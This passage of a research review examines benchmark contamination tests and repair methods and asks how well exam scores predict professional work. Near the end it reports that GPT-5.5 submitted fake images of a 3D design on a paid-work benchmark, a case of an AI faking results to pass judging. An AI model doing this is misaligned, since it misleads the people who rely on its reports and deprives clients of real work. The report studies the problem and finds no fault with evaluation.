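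Gemini 3 Flash's low averages are more informative, but an average of 14 could mean a few matching words in every continuation or a perfect match in one out of seven. Without the hint, the judge labelled most of the model's responses as refusals or inventions. The remaining 6% to 21%, depending on the exam, might have been partly faithful.

The way the researchers chose the questions also made memorization harder to detect. They started with about 68,000 questions and removed every one that any of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered correctly. This would probably have removed many of the questions that a model had memorized. The result therefore applies to the 5% of questions that remained and is weak evidence about Korean exams in general.

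### Guessing a hidden answer option

A model can often work out the right answer to a question it has never seen, but it has no obvious way to work out the exact wording of a wrong option. In a 2024 test based on this idea, Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option and asked the model to fill it in. With Amira's question, a tester might hide "The water became heavier" and show the rest. A model that has never seen the question might write "The water evaporated", which is just as plausible, so an exact match with the hidden option would be suspicious.

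Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, applied the test to new questions on machine learning and finance, which their system, FLAME, generated from textbooks. They kept only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words. For each question, they hid a random wrong option and showed the model the options before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden option much less often on the new questions than on three older benchmarks.

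The models still guessed some of the new options, which they could not have memorized. Islam and colleagues suspect that the options sometimes follow a pattern, such as 10, 20 and 30, after which anybody might guess 40. The older benchmarks may contain more patterns like this, so only part of the difference may come from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the FLAME questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, so these two models could have found the wrong answers easier to guess because they matched their own style. GPT-5.4 had no such advantage and showed the same difference.

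A looser version of the test flags far more questions. Reddy M and Karmakar ran it on the same 513 MMLU questions as their web search and counted a guess as a sign of memory if it shared at least half of its words with the hidden option. By that rule, "The water evaporated" would count as a memory of "The water shrank". They also hid a word in each question and flagged the question if the model restored it, although a fluent reader can often do that from context. Together, the two tests flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions across six models, compared with 13.8% in the web search.

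DeepSeek-R1's results in particular look like a technical fault. The model restored none of the hidden words or options exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. The paper calls this distributed memorization, but in another experiment the model scored only 29% on ordinary four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The scoring program was probably misreading the model's answers.

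The 13.8% and 72.5% figures don't measure the share of questions that the models memorized. A tester can treat a high guessing rate as evidence of exposure only after running the same test on comparable questions that the model can't have seen, as Islam and colleagues did. A low rate shows only that the model didn't produce the text when asked.

### Picking out the original wording

Recognizing a text takes less memory than reproducing it. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used a recognition quiz on SARA, a benchmark of short tax-law cases published in 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each case by swapping words while keeping the meaning. The researchers then took these steps:

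1. They showed a model four rewritten versions and "none of the above", and recorded which positions it tended to choose even though the original wasn't there.
2. They put the original in a position that the model chose less often than chance, and asked which version came from SARA.
3. They corrected for lucky choices with Cohen's kappa, (*p*o − *p*e)/(1 − *p*e). Here *p*o is how often the model picked the original and *p*e is how often it had picked that position without the original there.

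If a model picks the original 70% of the time and had previously picked that position 10% of the time, the result is 67%. The range in the table comes from trying different positions.

| Model | Quiz result | True-or-false questions | Exact tax | Exact tax, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 94.9% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82.0% | 90.4% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 67.1–73.0% | 89.7% | 73% | 65% |
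| o4-mini | 56.6–64.0% | 93.8% | 59% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 93.0% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0% | 93.8% | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 85.7% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 83.5% | 10% | 10% |

*A selection from the results. Models answered directly, without separate logic software.*

Models with higher quiz results tended to score higher on the benchmark, but Kordjamshidi and colleagues say this does not establish that one caused the other. Newer models are better at most things, possibly including telling a person's wording from another model's rewrite. The quiz corrects for a preference for certain positions but not for this skill. Running it on cases written after the models' release would show how often the models can pick the original without having seen it. Until then, we can't treat Gemini 3 Pro's 92% as the share of SARA it has memorized.

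The last column is a better guide to how much memory helped. When the researchers changed the numbers in the cases, most models lost 4 to 12 points, but the losses did not rise with the quiz results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest quiz result and lost only 4 points, while o4-mini lost 12. Gemini 3 Pro still calculated 74% of the new amounts correctly, so even if it had seen the whole benchmark, it could work out most of the answers without remembering them.

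### Comparing scores with a reference test

ConStat, which Dekoninck and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the effect of contamination on the score. It compares a suspected model with a group of reference models on both the benchmark and a reference test of the same skill. The reference test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a new set of similar questions or another established benchmark. ConStat fits a curve through the reference models' scores to account for one test being harder than the other.

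Suppose reference models that get 60% on the reference test usually get 65% on the benchmark. If the suspected model gets 60% on the reference test but 78% on the benchmark, it has an unexplained excess of 13 points. ConStat repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how often chance would produce an excess that large. A positive result is evidence of overfitting, whatever caused it, and gives its size. A negative result means only that no clear advantage was visible, so the model may still have seen the questions. The method also assumes that the reference models are clean. If they all gained equally from the same leak, their inflated scores would become the baseline.

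A related test in Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looks for inflation across a whole group of models. It predicts each model's score on the 2025 AIME from its score on MATH-500, using

logit(AIME 2025) = *α* + *β* × logit(MATH-500) + *γ* × *later*

where the logit of a score *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *later* is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME took place, and 0 for earlier ones. If the later models had trained on the AIME problems, *γ* should be positive. Among 90 models it was positive, but with a *p*-value of 0.15, so chance could easily explain it. The paper finds no clear evidence of inflated scores but does not rule out modest contamination.

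Using MATH-500 weakens the test because it could hide a leak or falsely suggest one. If later models had also seen more of MATH-500, both scores would be inflated and *γ* could stay near zero. If training in long reasoning helps more on the AIME than on MATH-500, *γ* could be positive without a leak. An average over 90 models could also hide a few that gained a lot.

### Repairing a contaminated score

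Some researchers change how a model generates answers so that it can't recite memorized ones, to try to recover the score it would have earned had it never seen the exam. They usually judge this repair by comparing the repaired model's average score with that of a model that never saw the questions. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that the two averages can match even if the repair has failed on every question.

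Researchers tested LNE-blocking, a method that tries to estimate how contaminated each question is and suppresses memorized answers accordingly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary practice questions to make a clean model, then trained a copy further with 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions mixed in. Each model answered every question 50 times. LNE-blocking brought the contaminated model's average to within about 2 points of the clean model's.

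That small gap came from large errors cancelling out. The model still did better than the clean one on some questions, which raised its average by 10.4 points, but the repair pushed it too low on others, which lowered the average by 8.4. Regardless of direction, the error averaged 18.8 points per question. Two runs of the clean model differed by only 4.1 points on the same measure, so random variation can't explain much of this error.

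Even the error per question can make a bad repair look good. The clean model failed nearly a quarter of the questions on every attempt, so a repair that made the model fail everything would have no error on those. Its average error across all questions would be 21.9 points, better than the 37.9 points with no repair. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. Failing everything then produces the worst error, 49.0 points. LNE-blocking's error is 29.3 points, hardly better than the 32.6 with no repair.

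Their own method, RailCap, detects when the model is returning to its most probable answer. When the last four tokens match part of that answer, it lowers the next token's probability to that of the second most probable token. RailCap had the smallest error of the methods they compared, but it was still 19.1 points. When the model had trained on paraphrased test questions instead, LNE-blocking raised the error from 25.5 points with no repair to 30.5.

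All of these measurements need a clean version of the same model, and outsiders almost never have one for a commercial model. They can still apply a repair and publish the lower score, but they can't check whether the model would have got that score without the leak.

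## Exam scores and performance on other work

An exam score that holds up on unseen years and changed questions is evidence of how well a model does other work, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company, only if models that do well on the exam also do well on that work.

### Agreement between tests

Models rank in much the same order on three American mathematics competitions, AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.8 between the competitions, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. But we would expect the rankings to agree, because all three competitions require short final answers to mathematics problems.

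Less similar tests also tend to agree. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One paragraph of its page swaps these last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

Researchers often summarise such data with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If that sum captures nearly all the variation, a single number describes each model almost as well as its full set of scores.

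Several studies have found one dominant component or factor:

- *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests of Danish. Questions from the citizenship exam, which is written for people, contributed most to the common factor.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports 75%, from a related method applied to 156 models and ten benchmarks.
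- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, one component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in cognitive test scores.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives about half, for the larger and more varied set of tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

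An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests researchers include.

### Why scores rise together

These percentages can be high even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose developers work on five tests of unrelated skills, and the average score on each rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four years. Within each year, models' scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between years is 500 and the variance within a year is 100, so any two tests have a correlation of 500/600, or 0.83. One component then explains (1 + 4 × 0.83)/5, or 87%, of the variance. Yet among models from the same year, a high score on one test doesn't help predict the scores on the other four.

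Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Release dates can't explain everything. When Krakauer analysed eight models released within about a year, one component still explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. But those models probably differed a lot in training compute, which would also raise or lower all their scores together. For models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the largest component explained 64%, which Krakauer sees as a sign of specialisation. There were only four such models, which is too few to establish a change. Four models can't produce more than three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

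Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. An exam score would predict performance on a new task in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would do so only if the developer had also worked on that task.

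The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data is a little evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at tasks such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, whose developer has concentrated on coding agents. The component is borderline significant, and Epoch AI says it is not very strong evidence. A better test would be whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill follow the general component. But outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it trained on.

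### Compressing text that nobody had published

Another argument that benchmarks measure something general comes from a task with no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 samples of newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. They measured how well 80 base models could predict each one. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need shorter codes. The compression rate is

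CR = 100 × (sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens)/(8 × length in bytes)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. For example, a four-letter token takes up 32 bits in an ordinary file. A model that gives it a probability of 1/4 can encode it in 2 bits, or about 6% of that. The best model's average rate was 6.0%.

Models that compressed the technical text better also scored higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (negative because a lower compression rate is better). The MMLU questions have been public for years, but few if any of the models could have trained on the new text. The models came in nearly the same order on new scientific papers and code as on MMLU, which would be hard to explain if leaked questions had largely determined their MMLU order.

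The correlation is weaker evidence of a general ability. Larger models tend to be better at both compression and the exam, and a curve based on size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression. The comparison with MMLU doesn't hold size constant, so we can't tell from it whether, of two models the same size, the one that compresses better would also do better on the exam. When Tan and colleagues adjusted for the models' general level, performance on scientific papers still correlated with performance on code (0.84), but performance on code had almost no correlation with performance on news (−0.02).

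### Final answers and proofs

In 2025, language models that found the right answers to hard competition problems could not always explain why the answers were right, although examiners can usually assume that a student can.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 87.5% of the 2025 AIME problems. It scored about 25% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs and selects students partly by their AIME scores. No other model scored above 5% in the original evaluation, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). The same group's results later that year show how much the type of task mattered.

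| Model | Four final-answer competitions | Project Euler, with code | 2025 International Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 55.0% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 47.5% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 12.5% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 16.3% | not tested |

Grok 4 scored 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on final answers but 20 points lower on proofs. The proof scores are imprecise because the Olympiad has only six problems, but the overall drop from final answers to proofs is far too large to be due to chance. The proof scores are also inflated, because each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose its own best one. One marker estimated that scores would otherwise have been below 10%.

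Training models to produce final answers probably contributed. Balunovic and colleagues report that Grok 4 often gave an answer with little or no justification. In their earlier tests, some models put a box around the whole proof, as they would around a final answer, or assumed that every problem required a numerical answer.

The best systems closed this gap quickly. Systems that developers announced soon after the 2025 International Olympiad scored 83%. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad, according to the news agency AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Weak proofs were therefore a temporary limitation. In 2025, models that scored about 90% on final answers scored anywhere from 12% to 38% on proofs, so using those models to predict proof scores from final-answer scores would badly underestimate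 the systems of 2026.

### Easy and hard questions on the gaokao

Examiners also assume that someone who can answer the hard questions can answer the easy ones. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for language models, using China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. The models took the June 2024 papers and had all been released before then. Fifty-four experienced markers graded the written answers without knowing that a machine had produced them. The models did about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first, although the last is much harder for pupils.

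The researchers then fitted the simplest item response model, in which the chance of a right answer falls as difficulty rises. The fit had an *R*² of about −0.2, which means that it predicted scores worse than using the average score for every question would. When they measured difficulty by how many tokens OpenAI's o1 used to reason about a question, *R*² rose to 0.10. A question's difficulty for one language model is therefore a slightly better guide to its difficulty for others, but it leaves 90% of the variation in scores unexplained.

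This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difficulty ratings came from human and language-model judgments, not from the share of pupils who got each question right. The item response equation also fixes how steeply scores fall as difficulty rises, so it would fit badly if the models' scores fell more gently. Finally, Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical curve rather than with individual pupils, whose marks would also scatter around it.

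On similar exams, some newer models don't fail easy questions while passing hard ones. GPT-5 Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on the Korean papers they took. The same can't be said of the gaokao's essays and long written answers, because markers disagree about them. In the 2024 study, they disagreed especially often about politics and history answers.

### Lawyers and financial analysts

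Professional exams seem closer to actual work, and companies like to report scores on them. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored at about the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, pointed out that this estimate relied on February candidates, many of whom were retaking the exam after failing in July. Comparing the same marks with those of first-time candidates, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. GPT-4 ranked lowest on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

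Scores have risen a lot since then. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 questions from mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Level I tests basic knowledge, Level II asks candidates to apply it to case studies, and Level III adds written answers about managing portfolios. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II, and all six reasoning models passed all three levels. The mock exams were behind a paywall and fairly new, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of contamination.

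Patel and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. Exam scores alone can't support that conclusion. Even people who pass the exam need professional experience to earn the qualification.

Performance was also less even than the headline scores suggest. The best models missed 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions. In one question that GPT-5 got wrong, two employees built a financial model for their own use and showed it to their employer, who didn't want it. They then sold it elsewhere and told the employer. The official answer is that they broke no rules, but GPT-5 answered that they had needed written consent first. On the 12 Level III multiple-choice questions about measuring investment performance, Gemini 3 Pro got eight wrong, while the much older GPT-4 got four wrong. With so few questions,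 a handful of faulty ones could explain this, but a high Level I score did not guarantee a good result on that topic.

The published scores can also be used to check whether one level predicts another. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between Level I and the multiple-choice part of Level III is 0.75, close to the median in Epoch AI's data. It falls to 0.14 without the three older models, which rank lowest on both. Among the six newer models, the correlation between Level I and Level III's written answers is 0.71. Six models are too few to measure a correlation well, but most of the agreement on the multiple-choice questions comes from the older models scoring lower on both levels. Five of the six newer models are also within three points of each other on Level I, so Level I barely distinguishes them.

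### Exams and paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole pieces of paid work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that research benchmarks often test isolated skills and so give limited insight into automation. The index's 240 projects come from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Each project comes with a client's brief and any files the freelancer received. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

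When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 1.25%, or three of 240 projects, though the same model had scored 97.6% on the Level I finance exams. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026 and puts Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%.

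Exam scores could show little of this progress because they were already near the maximum. Grok 4 got 98% on the Korean mathematics paper in 2025 and completed about 2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 5.5 got every question right on the next year's Korean papers, which were similar, and completed about 21% of the projects.

There are several reasons for the gap between exams and projects:

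- **Errors add up.** A project fails if any essential part is wrong. If a project had 40 such parts, and a model got each one right 97.6% of the time without noticing its mistakes, it would complete only 38% of projects.
- **The work needs other skills.** An agent may have to open a design file, use specialist software and check how the result looks, none of which a finance exam tests.
- **The surrounding software matters.** In the tests of Fable 5, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from better agent software and larger budgets.

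A low automation rate on these projects shows that near-perfect exam scores don't imply an ability to do office work in general, but a model's finance score could still accurately reflect its ability in finance. A person who had passed every finance exam would also fail most of these projects, since few people can both design a building and edit a video.

Hong (2026) found a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its Capabilities Index. Those two could still be the best of the six at this work. A correlation between tests can help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model is good enough for the job.

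### Testing whether an exam predicts a task

Someone who wants to use an exam score as evidence about a job can measure the relationship directly:

1. Test a varied group of models on both the exam and the job, with people judging the work.
2. Fit a curve that predicts job performance from exam scores.
3. Check whether the curve predicts better than release date or model size alone, and whether it works among models of similar age.
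4. Leave the curve unchanged and use it to predict the results of models built later.

The fourth step matters most, because a curve can fit existing models well for reasons that don't last. The Remote Labor Index team ran into this problem when it tried to replace human judges with automated ones. The team calibrated the automated judges on older models, and 新智元 reports that these judges then overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though they still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its design, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model file. An exam score is an even less direct substitute for human judgment of the work, so it needs at least the same check.

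Existing research includes parts of this approach. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* sets out a test that estimates models' abilities from some benchmarks and uses them to predict scores on one left out. The paper's hypothesis is that principal components will predict these scores less well than factor models, because they also capture what is specific to each benchmark. The time horizon from METR, a research organisation, allows a closer comparison with work. It is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to one reader's notes on Epoch AI's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predictions of the time horizon from a single benchmark had a median *R*² of 0.62, worse than predictions from many benchmarks combined. At that *R*², the typical error is about 62% as large as the error from predicting the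 average for every model. The single benchmarks that did better shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their advantage may have been luck.

Even a relationship that passes all four steps needs checking again with each new generation of models. Once buyers rely on an exam, developers have a reason to train models for it, and training on similar questions can raise a model's score without improving its performance on the work the score used to predict.
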